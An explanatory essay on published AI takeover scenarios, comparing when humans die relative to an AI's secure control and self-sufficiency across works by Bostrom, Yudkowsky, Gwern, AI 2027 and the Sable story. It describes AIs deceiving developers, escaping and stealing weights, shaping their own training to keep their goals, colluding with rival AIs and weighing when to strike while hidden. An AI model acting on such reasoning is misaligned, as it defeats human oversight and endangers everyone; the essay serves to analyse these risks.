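# When humans die in published AI takeover scenarios

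## The scenarios and how to compare their timing

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A mild case is a chatbot that flatters its users because flattery earned good ratings in training. People who write about catastrophic risk have severe cases in mind, in which systems plan far ahead, act against their developers' intentions and are not controlled by any other group of humans. An AI takeover would occur if such systems gained effectively all power. Nobody has seen a takeover, so the literature consists of arguments and scenarios, which are stories, often with dates, about how one might happen.

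Published AI takeover scenarios differ sharply in what happens to people. A takeover is a change in who holds power, so it does not by itself determine how many people die, or when. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all the power of Earth's civilisation, whether or not anyone dies. The definition excludes cases where AIs buy their power from humans under deals they largely honour, and cases where digital human minds hold a good share of the power.

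Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) also separates the two. It breaks the worry into six claims and describes a danger that people alive today will see humanity permanently disempowered. The sixth claim, made separately, is that this would be an existential catastrophe (roughly, the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects). Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10%. Neither figure is an estimate of the chance of extinction.

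### Control, self-sufficiency and death

The scenarios differ mainly in the timing of a few events. Secure control is the point after which humans could no longer reverse the takeover, whether or not they know it. The open action is the first step that humans can recognise as hostile. It can come years after secure control, or before it, as the start of a war that the AI might still lose.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who edits the newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*, proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone in January 2026. A population of AIs is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died, using the chips, power stations, factories and robots already in place. At first, robots would have to repair the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. For the population to grow, the robots would then have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into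 silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power plants. Cotra told Clara Collier, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, that such a system needs no cognitive or physical labour from humans.

Skill alone does not make an AI self-sufficient. A system that could run every power plant in the world still depends on humans if humans run the plants. Cotra also expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody knows how replaceable the remaining human workers are, so any single date for self-sufficiency is a simplification.

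The third event is the death of most or all humans, and the time to death is the interval between secure control and that event. Cotra points out that if AIs killed everyone before they were self-sufficient, they would not survive either. But she finds it plausible that AIs could securely control the world before they were self-sufficient, while humans still did key physical jobs for them.

An invented example shows how much the order matters. Three writers each have most of humanity dying in 2040.

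| | Secure control | Self-sufficiency | Most people die | Time to death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 2032 | 2038 | 2040 | 8 years |
| Story B | 2040 | 2036 | 2040 | weeks |
| Story C | 2040 | 2046 | 2040 | weeks |

In story A, the AI quietly takes control of governments and armies in 2032, has people build its robots and chip plants for six years, and kills them two years after it stops needing them. In story B, companies automate the whole supply chain by 2036 for ordinary commercial reasons, and humans could still switch the AI off until it attacks in 2040. In story C, the AI attacks when its industry is half built, so it has to keep several million survivors working until 2046, whatever its attitude to them.

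A and B give similar dates for the deaths, but comparing only those dates hides a difference in when people could still have prevented them. In A, the last useful chance comes in 2032 and eight peaceful-looking years follow, while in B people could still have acted in 2039.

New evidence would also change the timing differently in each story. If robotics took ten years longer than all three writers assumed, the killing in A would move to 2050 while secure control stayed in 2032, so the time to death would grow to 18 years. In B, if the AI waits for its factories, the attack and the moment of control would be delayed equally, and the time to death would still be a matter of weeks. In C, the date of the attack would not change, but the survivors would work for longer.

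In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", the robots kill nearly all humans before they can survive without them. A factory makes the robots as artificial workers from synthetic living matter, using a secret formula, and they cannot reproduce. They revolt and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. But one of the humans has already burned the formula. The robots wear out, cannot make successors, and beg the builder to rediscover a secret he never knew. Čapek leaves them a way out in the last scene, where two robots fall in love. His robots want to live but misjudge their position. Cotra's constraint therefore binds only an AI that wants to go on existing and judges its own position correctly.

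### Four outcomes

The published scenarios fall into four groups according to what happens to people. In the first, people die as soon as the AI acts openly. In the second, they die after a build-up, once robots can do the work that humans did for the AI. In the third, people gradually lose their jobs, then their influence, and in the worse versions their food and water. There is no coup, and often no clear date when humans lost control. In the fourth, some or most people live on under AI rule.

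Many stories combine them. In Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, 97% of humanity dies within months of an attack, and the AI then keeps the rest alive. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025), the AI gains control by making itself useful, much as in a story of gradual loss, and kills nearly everyone within hours about two and a half years later. A single label for the whole story would hide this mix, so each group of people in it needs its own date.

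Extinction, the death of every human, also needs separate treatment from the death of most. On a chart of expected fatalities (the average share of people killed, with each outcome weighted by its probability), Clymer's story, in which 3% survive, would look almost the same as one with no survivors. But Cotra's constraint applies in full only when no one survives.

### What counts as death

Most of these writers use "die" in the ordinary sense, but that sense doesn't clearly cover everything a sufficiently advanced AI could do to people. It might scan a person's brain, destroy the body and run the scan as a digital mind, known in the literature as an upload. Redwood Research counts this as a death if the person would object to it on reflection, including because of what happens to them afterwards, but not if they agreed to it or would come to accept it.

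The consent rule is reasonable as ethics, but it can make deaths hard to date. In *AI 2027*, robots scan the brains of the people the AI has killed and store the copies for later study or revival. While the copies are in storage, the victims are dead by any definition. But if the AI revived them a century later and they were glad of it, a strict application of the rule might mean that they no longer counted as having died in 2030. For comparing timings, it is safer to use the date of biological death and record separately what happens to the copies.

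An AI could also alter people's minds while leaving their bodies alive. Redwood Research's example is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it highly. On this view, such a change counts as death if the person did not give informed consent and either would think it about as bad as dying or ends up with wildly different preferences. A writer who counts bodies would class the story as survival, while Greenblatt would class it as close to total death. He expects such cases to be unlikely, so they should not change the totals much.

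His definition of extinction requires every human in the universe to be dead within 300 years of the takeover, and because of it. A population that made an informed choice to die out would not qualify, nor would a decline that took 400 years. The time limit matters for stories of gradual loss, where the last deaths may come very late.

### Forecasts, nightmares and illustrations

Some dates in these scenarios are estimates and others only serve the story, and the writers usually make clear which. Kokotajlo and his co-authors, who include a former OpenAI researcher and a top-ranked forecaster, meant theirs as estimates and wrote that "our goal is predictive accuracy." They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, took comments from over 100 people, and wanted their claims to be concrete enough for others to judge years later who had been right.

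However, they added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their modal year for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across cognitive work), and that their medians were somewhat later. The mode is the single most likely year, while the median is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. A forecaster who gave 2027 a 20% chance and each of the next twenty years 4% would have a mode of 2027 and a median of 2035.

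The later dates in *AI 2027* are subject to this uncertainty and more. *AI 2027* describes its forecast through 2026 as substantially more grounded than what follows. During 2027, its scenario has AI go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating every human at every task, but it allows that this could happen up to five times slower or faster. At five times slower, that year of progress would take five years. If nothing else changed, the last plausible chance of human control would move from December 2027 to December 2031, and the killing from mid-2030 to mid-2034. The two and a half years between them would stay the same, because that interval depends on separate assumptions about how fast an AI can build factories and when people start to get in its way.

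AI 2027 also cites a track record. In August 2021, one of its authors wrote a scenario that anticipated, among other things, broad export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. This is decent evidence of skill at forecasting AI over a few years, but it is hardly evidence about the motives of a superintelligence in 2030. AI 2027 concedes this when it compares that part of the work to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

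Clymer says his story is not a prediction. He does not expect AI progress to be as fast or as untamable as it is in the story, which he calls "my worst nightmare" and describes as a sample from the most devastating futures he still finds plausible. He also warns that his guesses about the details are probably wildly off. In the story, a faked order starts the war in July 2026, and the plague breaks out two weeks into the war, though it is dated June 2026. Both months have now passed without either event. This does not count against Clymer, since he never forecast them, and anything readers can learn about timing from the story comes from its sequence of steps.

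Other writers use scenarios to help readers picture an argument made elsewhere. Holden Karnofsky describes his Cold Takes post *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* as "more about visualizing possibilities than about providing arguments". The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wrote the scenarios in *Advanced AI Possible Futures* for policymakers and says they are not predictive. It would be a mistake to compare a year from either of these with one from *AI 2027* as if both were forecasts.

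### Earlier ways of sorting the stories

Attempts to classify takeover stories have mostly sorted them by cause. In 2021 two researchers compared seven stories on three variables: whether AI capability jumps suddenly or grows step by step, whether one AI system takes over or many do, and what kind of misaligned goals the systems have. They also argued that a takeover becomes irreversible sooner when the AI's goals are further from what humans want, because such an AI does not have to keep the world looking good while it gains power. This is useful for comparing when AI control becomes secure, but only in relative terms, and they gave no comparable account of how long people live afterwards.

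The speed variable measures how fast AI capability grows, not how fast people die. Andrew Critch's "flash economy" story counts as fast because several systems become superintelligent within months. The first year is wonderful for people, but by the second they can no longer resist effectively. They die only later, as farmland, drinking water and oxygen dwindle.

Scott Alexander's 2023 post on Astral Codex Ten, *Tales of Takeover in CCF World*, starts from Tom Davidson's Compute-Centric Framework, a forecast in which AI progress is fast but continuous and no single system leaps ahead of the rest. Alexander tells three scenarios and four shorter ones, which differ mainly in who ends up with power and whether AI factions have any reason to tolerate humans. One such reason is that humans could still do enough damage to make a fight not worth having, though Alexander thinks this protection runs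 out as AI grows stronger. He has the shift in power take three or four years but gives no date for deaths, and in some of the scenarios there may be none.

CFG had the most systematic method. Its researchers chose nine yes-or-no parameters, such as whether AI can speed up its own research threefold and whether the United States and China are in an escalating race. These allow 512 combinations. The team discarded the inconsistent, implausible and irrelevant ones and grouped the rest into about ten typical futures. The parameters are sensible for a government deciding on AI policy in the next few years, but none of them concerns robots, mines or factories. Story A, in which eight years pass between AI taking control and humans dying, could therefore fall into the same group as story C.

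## Humans killed as soon as the AI acts openly

In the fastest takeover scenarios, an AI prepares in secret, and the first thing people notice is the attack that kills them. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, described this sequence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the most quoted version in his essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022).

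"Immediate" here means immediately after the open action, so the time to death can still be longer. Suppose an AI finishes placing an undetectable, unstoppable weapon in March and uses it in June. People die within seconds of the open action, but the time to death, counted from March, is three months. Anyone who became suspicious in April was already too late to prevent the deaths.

### Three versions of the strike

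*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on AI takeover, summarises the four phases he describes. First, researchers build an AI that can improve itself. Second, it becomes better than they are at designing AI, and its abilities increase rapidly. Third, it prepares in secret. It makes a long-term plan, pretends to be cooperative, escapes any confinement and gathers money, computers and human helpers. Fourth, once it is strong enough not to need secrecy, it acts openly, perhaps starting with a strike that eliminates the human species. Bostrom imagines that the AI has already spread a weapon around the world in undetectable amounts, and that the weapon takes effect everywhere at a pre-set time.

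Bostrom doesn't think the strike is essential. An AI that was sure humans couldn't interfere might just start building, and people would die as solar panels, reactors and computing centres covered the land they lived on, perhaps within days or weeks. He gives no dates and warns readers not to fixate on the details, since a superintelligence could probably find a better plan than any human can.

In Yudkowsky's version, losing to a very capable AI would be at least as deadly as a scenario in which everyone "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". In his example, the AI has commercial laboratories make biological parts to its design and gets an unwitting person to combine them. The result is a crude molecular factory, which is used to build more advanced machines. These copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's bodies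 and kill them when a timer runs out.

Yudkowsky calls this plan a lower bound. He chose it because he thinks it is clearly within the laws of physics, and he expects a real superintelligence to do at least as well. His sentence about everyone dying at once is therefore mainly about how completely humans would lose, and isn't a forecast that the deaths would be simultaneous. He gives no year and doesn't say how long the preparation would take.

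The pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) to help readers imagine a very fast takeover that uses only known kinds of machine learning. Most of it happens in about a week. An experimental AI copies itself out of a company's computers overnight, steals cryptocurrency, rents computing power and breaks into about a billion devices. On Monday it turns people against each other online and knocks out a government AI while that AI's operators are still double-checking its advice to push the big red button. On Wednesday a few people work out what is spreading, and on Thursday they start cutting off large parts of the internet.

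People in this story get a warning. The deaths come later, between the second Friday and a section headed "1 Month", or between two days and about three and a half weeks after the discovery. Gwern describes swarms of tiny machines that consume people and hints at nuclear war. He never states that the last human has died, but he strongly implies it. Biology and the future of the universe "part ways forever", and the headings for one year, one decade and one century have nothing under them.

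| | When humans find out | When they die | Hidden preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | At the strike | At a pre-set time, or over days or weeks of construction | Length not given |
| Yudkowsky | At the strike | Within the same second | Length not given |
| Gwern's story | After about a week | Later in the first month | About a week |

### Why strike once, and why so soon

Holden Karnofsky calls the reasoning behind such stories the "standard" argument in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*. Applied to the timing of deaths, it has four steps:

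1. The AI is far better than humans at planning, persuasion, hacking and inventing technology.
2. It can turn these abilities into advanced manufacturing without first building a robot industry that people would see.
3. A warning would let people resist, or let them build a rival AI.
4. The AI therefore hides until a single attack is enough, and makes that attack complete.

Bostrom states the claim about capability in terms of six tasks an AI could have a "superpower" in: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, making money and improving its own intelligence. An AI has a superpower only if it is substantially better at that task than the rest of civilisation combined. It need not start with all six, because an AI that was good enough at improving itself could acquire the others.

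The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, objects that a large gain in intelligence doesn't necessarily bring a matching gain in power. Brains grew a lot before humans appeared, but no species gained power on the human scale. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse, and Davis asks what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. This is a fair reason to doubt that the superpowers will arrive automatically as intelligence increases. The objection is much weaker for an AI that already has them, since Bostrom defines them by what the AI can achieve.

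Bostrom also assumes that no other AI is as capable as this one when it makes its plan. If several companies had systems of similar ability, another system might notice the preparations or be making preparations of its own.

The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) reconstructs, as a formal argument, Bostrom's explanation of why an AI would kill people. The first superintelligence may have the power to shape the future, could easily have goals quite unlike human ones, and would probably have reason to acquire resources without limit. Humans consist of useful resources. If this argument works, it gives the AI a reason to kill people at some point, but not immediately. The only reason to hurry is that people who are still alive and know what the AI is doing could cut the power to data centres, bomb them, or train another AI.

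Yudkowsky supposes that two years after one group can build an AI capable of destroying the world, five more groups will be able to. An AI that wanted the future for itself would therefore have about two years to win or quietly stop the others. That is much longer than the week in Gwern's story, where the AI hurries for a different reason. It works out that lying low for years or even decades would raise its chance of success, provided nobody had noticed its escape. It can't be sure of that, so it moves fast. In fact nobody had noticed, and Gwern calls the decision the biggest mistake it would ever make.

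Whether the AI should attack now or wait can depend on a small difference in the risk of discovery. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack today would succeed with 90% probability, and that another year of preparation would raise this to 99%. If each month of waiting carries a 1% risk that humans discover the AI and shut it down, its chance of staying hidden for the year is about 89% (0.99^12). Waiting then gives an overall chance of success of about 88%, so the AI should attack now. If the monthly risk is only 0.5%, waiting gives about 93%, so it should wait.

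If warning humans is dangerous for an AI, it has a reason to keep its plans secret, but not necessarily to strike early, because a sufficiently well-hidden AI can wait. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that a digital system does not age and could gain more from covert restraint than from a quick move. Decades seems too long if rivals are two years behind, unless the AI can sabotage them without revealing itself. A wait of months or a few years is consistent with the argument for secrecy.

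The AI also doesn't need to kill everyone at once to stop people from responding. It needs to disable governments, armies, laboratories and whoever can switch off its computers. Scattered survivors without electricity or communications would pose little threat for a long time, and one attack probably couldn't reach everyone. The four steps support a sudden mass killing much better than the death of every human in the same second.

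### The build-up happens before the strike

Stories of immediate death also include the construction work found in slower ones, though they can seem to skip it. Bostrom describes a whole phase of covert preparation, and Yudkowsky's AI goes through several generations of machines before anyone dies. Gwern describes this work most briefly, using part of one sentence to say that the AI starts to manufacture hardware for its own needs.

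A fast build-up is also more likely to stay secret. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* estimates that, on the molecular route, obtaining the biological material would take a few weeks and the first machines would take a few days to copy themselves. At the 1% monthly risk of discovery from the earlier example, a two-month build-up would have a 98% chance of staying hidden, and a ten-year build-up a 30% chance. If molecular manufacturing took ten years to develop, the strike would come ten years later, and people would probably discover the AI first.

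The length of the hidden phase also matters to people, because in Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's versions they have no useful time to act once the AI strikes. The same post suggests shutting down DNA synthesis laboratories and developing ways to detect molecular machines, both of which would have to happen before the strike.

### Who maintains the AI afterwards

An AI runs on chips and electricity, and people supply both. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes Cotra's point about self-sufficiency in a direct reply to Yudkowsky's sentence. It argues that an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself too. Graphics chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in existence. Each step depends on a few key companies, and much of the knowledge is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job.

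An AI might be able to learn skills such as making semiconductors and maintaining its own power grid, but it would have to practise to be confident that it had learned them. People would notice this practice much more easily than they would notice the AI lying about its goals. The AI could instead persuade or coerce people who already have the skills, but they are spread across many companies and countries, so this is harder than winning over a small group it has picked for the purpose.

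One reader commented that the post was written with no effort to see the problem from the AI's side, and so misses obvious partial solutions. The criticism has some merit. Before the attack, an AI could stockpile chips that last five years or more, giving it several years to restart production. It could also use manufacturing methods that are too slow and expensive for any commercial chipmaker. Electricity is more urgent, because a grid without repair crews could fail within days, but solar panels last for decades and could keep a small data centre running. These measures all reduce the number of machines the AI needs on the first day, but it would still need some, for example to replace a failed cable. The same reader agreed that the AI would need the Earth to stay habitable for humans for some time, and thought the interesting question was how long.

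*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* concludes, as Cotra does, that only an AI that wants to rule a world without humans needs machines that can operate without them.

AI Impacts accepts that its objection doesn't cover an AI indifferent to its own survival, and notes that some humans commit murder-suicide. But most long-term goals give an AI a reason to survive, and an AI without such goals would have less reason to seize the world's resources. The standard argument that an AI would kill everyone therefore assumes an AI that would care about its power supply.

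The robotic infrastructure post considers what an AI could do if neither molecular manufacturing nor extreme superintelligence were possible. The AI would take over one country through human puppets, build robots there, and use biological weapons, nuclear weapons and drones against everyone else. The post allows about a year for the building, with chip factories as the main difficulty, and expects the robot industry to grow to a size comparable to the whole world economy. These figures are hard to combine, because a country that started with a tenth of world output would have to double its output about every three and a half months. It would also have to keep foreign governments from noticing, which the post says could be difficult. With a slower build-up, the scenario becomes one in which people die once robots can replace them, as in the later, slower scenario Yudkowsky wrote with Nate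 Soares.

### The molecular shortcut

Yudkowsky's example includes an answer to the maintenance problem. He claims that a sufficiently capable AI could easily reach "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". Molecular machines would kill people, and then they or their successors would build whatever the AI needed, including new computers. If a microscopic factory can copy itself from sunlight and air, the AI can have a replacement workforce before it attacks without anyone seeing a robot.

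There are few substitutes. One candidate is a visible robot industry that people have already built for their own reasons, with a robot in every home, but the AI could not strike until that industry existed. Another is programmable living organisms.

Since 2022, several writers have examined whether the microscopic version could work. *Grey goo is unlikely* individually examines the proposed basic differences that would let self-replicating microscopic machines outperform living cells. A machine that worked by melting material, as most 3D printers do, would fail because large temperature differences can't persist over such small distances. A machine made largely of some rare material would struggle to find enough of it outside a controlled environment, just as a shortage of iron often limits the growth of bacteria and algae. Similarly, Gwern's story rules out, on grounds of thermodynamics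 and chemistry, a single virus-sized machine that can take apart any molecule. It instead uses a cooperating mixture of simpler machines loosely modelled on cells.

Yudkowsky's own version relies on "diamondoid bacteria", tiny replicators made of diamond-like material. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, the computational physicist titotal (2023) examines how far research on the proposed construction method has got, which technical problems it has met, and how much machine learning might speed it up. Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham answered titotal's questions about the experimental side. A critic commenting on the LessWrong copy, *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, objected that this evidence had basically no bearing on the disagreement. titotal replied that the post tested one method Yudkowsky had proposed, that the state of the research was surely relevant to that method's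 feasibility, and that the post had never claimed to debunk AI risk as a whole.

Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about how much we can infer from human difficulties about what a much more capable designer could do. Yudkowsky has one good precedent. Critics used to ask how anyone could know that even a superintelligence would solve protein folding, and he notes that the question became rarer after AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He and Soares defend the technology in their later story similarly in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that each specific technology is speculative, but think it a safer prediction that a superintelligence would get close to the limits of physics.

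Even if they are right about the limits, how soon an AI could strike depends on how long it would take to approach those limits. Thinking faster does not speed up a chemical reaction or a delivery van. If the first working molecular factory took 200 rounds of laboratory work, each depending on the last and lasting three days, the work would take 600 days even if the AI spent almost no time thinking between rounds. If it could run ten experiments at once, it might finish in two months, but it would need more laboratories and more helpers, any of whom might ask questions. Nobody knows whether the real number of rounds is closer to five or five thousand. Decades of slow human progress are weak evidence that such machines are impossible, and somewhat better evidence that inventing them takes many experiments.

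Engineered biology avoids some of these doubts, because living cells show that microscopic self-replication works. The arguments in *Grey goo is unlikely* concern machines that are supposed to outperform biology, so they don't rule out engineered organisms. However, such organisms would be better at killing people than at doing their work. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* points out that an AI could not move its computations into biological material, so it would still depend on chips, power stations and physical labor. An AI with biological weapons but no molecular factories could kill the people who maintain it, but nobody would be left to do their work, so it would have good reason to wait for ordinary robots.

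## Humans killed once robots can replace them

An AI that still depends on human workers may let them build the robots that will replace them, then kill them once the robots can do the work it needs, such as repairing power lines. Two detailed scenarios from 2025 work this way. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people die about two and a half years after they lose control of the AI. In the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI called Sable needs people for about three years. Both AIs spend most of that time getting people to build things for them.

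### From lost control to the attack

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems gradually take over its research. In autumn 2027, OpenBrain's staff find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. A committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using it, partly because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

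By December 2027, the senior officials with access to Agent-5 spend hours a day talking to it. It could plausibly attempt an open coup that month, but people could probably still shut it down, so it gains influence through good advice and small political favours instead. The scenario describes that month as probably the last in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

In 2028 the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, works out what Agent-5 is doing. DeepCent-2's goals are also misaligned, though differently, and the two AIs agree to support each other against humans. Each warns its own government that the other country is building terrifying new weapons. Both governments respond by creating special economic zones, where AI plans production and ordinary regulations don't apply. Investors put trillions of dollars into the zones, and people who have lost their jobs elsewhere come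 for the very high pay. Agent-5's factory designs are generations ahead of anything these workers know. It talks them through every detail using smartphones and augmented reality glasses, so they don't need to understand what they are building.

Some of these factories make consumer goods and some make weapons, but most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month. *AI 2027* estimates that a fully independent robot economy would double in about a year, based on comparisons with car factories and wartime industry. The zones grow faster because they can buy what they lack from the surrounding human economy.

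The arms race ends in 2029 with a treaty. The two AIs propose that both countries replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want America, China and everyone else to flourish. International monitors watch the United States install it on all the chips that ran Agent-5. The treaty is really a compromise between the two AIs, and Consensus-1 inherits the goals of both. Humans have also lost the only other system that could have exposed Agent-5 or fought it. By late 2029 new zones are opening around the world, and people realise that they are obsolete. A few industries still sell things to the robot economy. Everyone else either pretends to do a job or lives comfortably on a basic income.

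By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 easily gets permission to expand into areas where people live, and for about three months it builds around the residents. In mid-2030 it attacks with biological weapons. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

The time to death, from the end of December 2027 to the middle of 2030, is therefore about two and a half years. For the victims, the attack is almost as sudden as the one Bostrom imagined, because it is also the AI's first openly hostile act. The scenario doesn't give an exact date when the AI becomes self-sufficient. If this happens when people find themselves obsolete, in late 2029, then the AI spends about two years replacing them and kills them about half a year later.

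A million robots a month is few compared with the human workforce. If output doubled once a year from the end of 2028, the factories would make about 17 million robots during 2029 and a total of about 32 million by mid-2030. The world has more than three billion workers, roughly a hundred for each robot. In the story, economic growth also speeds up by a factor of about 30 over a few years, which would shorten the economy's doubling time from 20 years to about eight months. If robot output doubled that fast, the total by mid-2030 would still be only about 45 million.

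This is less of a problem for the scenario because an AI that plans to kill everyone only has to replace the people who keep its own mines, factories and power plants running, not teachers, waiters or most farmers. Its robots can also work day and night. But nobody knows how many people it would have to replace. If it were 500 million, there would not be enough robots in 2030 at either rate of growth.

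### Why the AI waits, and why it stops waiting

In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 waits "unusually long (by human standards)" before killing people, because it cares a great deal about succeeding reliably and can raise its chance of winning by gathering more power first. It kills the remaining people once it finds them too much of an impediment to its expansion.

Agent-5 has good reason to wait, given everything else in the story. A hidden AI has to hurry if people might discover it, but by 2028 hardly anyone with power suspects Agent-5, and those who do suspect it look like cranks. It therefore loses little by waiting, and even a successful early attack would leave it with no workers.

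The AI has a weaker reason to kill people in mid-2030. They hardly obstruct it, since it has captured their governments and media and gets building permits easily. They are in the way mainly because they live on land the AI could use, and because the robot economy is growing too fast to avoid pollution. Consensus-1 could move them, or leave them some land and accept slightly slower growth. It kills them instead because of the goals it inherits. The scenario describes Agent-4 as caring about what humans want about as much as most humans care about what insects want, so a small inconvenience is enough reason for such an AI to kill them.

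The dates when humans lose control and when they are attacked depend on different assumptions. If Consensus-1 cared about people even a little, it might not attack them in mid-2030, but humans would still have lost control in December 2027.

The starting date for the count is also debatable. In early 2028 people still ran the power stations, and soldiers could presumably still have bombed the data centres. But they had no convincing evidence that they should stop Agent-5, which was advising them and was very good at reassuring them. *AI 2027* treats control as lost once people have no realistic chance of using the physical means they still have. A stricter definition might put secure AI control in 2029, when automated weapons would have defeated any attempt to stop it, making the time to death about a year. The difference matters to anyone who thinks a whistleblower or a failed test could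 have changed minds in 2028.

### What the revised forecasts change

Kokotajlo and his co-authors moved their forecasts of AI progress later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Those forecasts do not cover how long people would live after a takeover.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, AI companies automate their own work in four steps. In March 2027, an AI matches the best human programmers in AI research, while working faster and at low cost. In August, AI can do all the intellectual work of AI research. In November, it is vastly better at this work than the best human, and in December it is much better than the best human at every intellectual task. Agent-5 gains control of the government at about the time of the last step. If the steps shift by a few years, the loss of control and the killing shift by the same amount, as in the slower version of the scenario discussed earlier, because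 a forecast about programming contains almost no information about how fast factories can multiply.

A delay in AI research can shorten the time to death, because robotics would in practice keep advancing in the meantime. If AI progress took three years longer and ordinary companies were already making a million robots a month by the end of 2030, the AI could skip most of the first year of building, and the time to death might fall to about 18 months. If robotics stalled as well, the time to death would stay the same or grow.

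For people who want to prevent a takeover, extra years before it are much more useful than extra years after it. On their book's website, in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that extra time can matter a lot, but only if humanity uses it to change course. For example, governments could require every DNA synthesis laboratory to check its orders, and could spend heavily on securing the internet. They doubt that either measure would help much against a superintelligence, which would look for a channel that nobody had thought to close. In their view, the realistic time to stop a rogue superintelligence is before anyone creates it. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, that means November or December 2027 at the latest, so the two and a half years that follow would not help anyone prevent the deaths.

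### Sable and its plague

In Yudkowsky and Soares's own story, people survive about as long, but for more complicated reasons. The story appears in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which SuperSummary's study guide of the same name summarises chapter by chapter. A company called Galvanic tests its new model, Sable, by running it overnight on 200,000 chips to solve difficult mathematics problems. During the night Sable realises that it could get more of what it wants without the company's restrictions. It can't simply leave, but it knows that the engineers will train it further on whatever thinking leads to good answers. So it solves a few of the problems while repeating the thoughts it wants future copies to have, and the engineers train those thoughts into the model.

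Corporate customers then install copies of Sable on their own networks, and the copies start to coordinate. They steal the file that contains the model and set up an unmonitored copy on 2,000 chips. Sable has escaped, but it is not yet a superintelligence and has no safe way to become one. Further training would change its goals, and it doesn't understand its own mind well enough to redesign it by hand. Galvanic failed to build an AI that shared the company's goals, and Sable has the same problem in building a smarter version of itself.

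The AI settles for slower methods. It replaces Galvanic's next public model, Sable-mini, with a version it designed, which lets it study and manipulate people all over the world. It also earns money as a remote freelancer, befriends lonely people, promotes robotics research and keeps a few advanced robots in an isolated barn.

After about five months, Sable's main worry is competition. It can sabotage rival companies by spoiling their training runs and causing scandals, but it can't reach some military laboratories that keep their computers off the internet. If one of these laboratories built a stronger AI, Sable might lose everything. So it needs to weaken humanity soon, but it still relies on people for electricity and chips, so it can't use a disease that kills everyone. As SuperSummary explains, Sable needs one that lets it choose whom to save.

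Sable restricts a specialised copy of itself so that it follows orders, and the copy designs a highly contagious virus. The virus causes what seems like a mild cold, then cancer about a month later. Everyone blames a careless researcher. The story then follows roughly this timeline:

| Time since the overnight test | What happens | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | The virus spreads around the world | Run everything |
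| 1 year | A tenth of humanity has died | Run most things, and no longer resist automation |
| 2 years | The cancers return, and factories start to make humanoid robots | Work beside the robots that replace the dead |
| 3 years | Sable becomes a superintelligence | Run a shrinking share of the infrastructure |
| Soon afterwards | The last humans die | Nothing |

The pandemic gives Sable several things it couldn't easily have taken. Each patient needs an individual treatment, which at first takes Sable-mini an hour to design, so governments and companies use every AI chip in the world to run Sable-mini, leaving none to train a rival. AI researchers die in unusually large numbers because many attended a conference in San Francisco as the virus began to spread. Employers who have lost staff stop objecting to automation, so Sable gets its robots. Since Sable designs the treatments, it can also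 keep alive the workers it most needs.

About 800 million people die in the first six months of the outbreak, while Sable still depends on humans. Sable needs enough workers to keep the data centres running, but that doesn't protect any particular person. The book's pandemic also comes in several waves, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which explains the changes made for a video version. The deaths are therefore spread over more than two years, so no single time to death describes them all. If Sable's control is taken to be secure about a year in, when it has the chips and nobody resists automation, many of its victims are already dead and the last survivors have about two years left.

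The plan looks risky for Sable, because a plague that killed the wrong chip engineers could stop production for years. Agent-5 gets its factories without killing anyone, because governments and investors want them anyway, and it makes a treaty with its main rival. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably not insist on the plague. They call the story's details illustrations and predict only its ending, in which humanity has no chance against a superintelligence.

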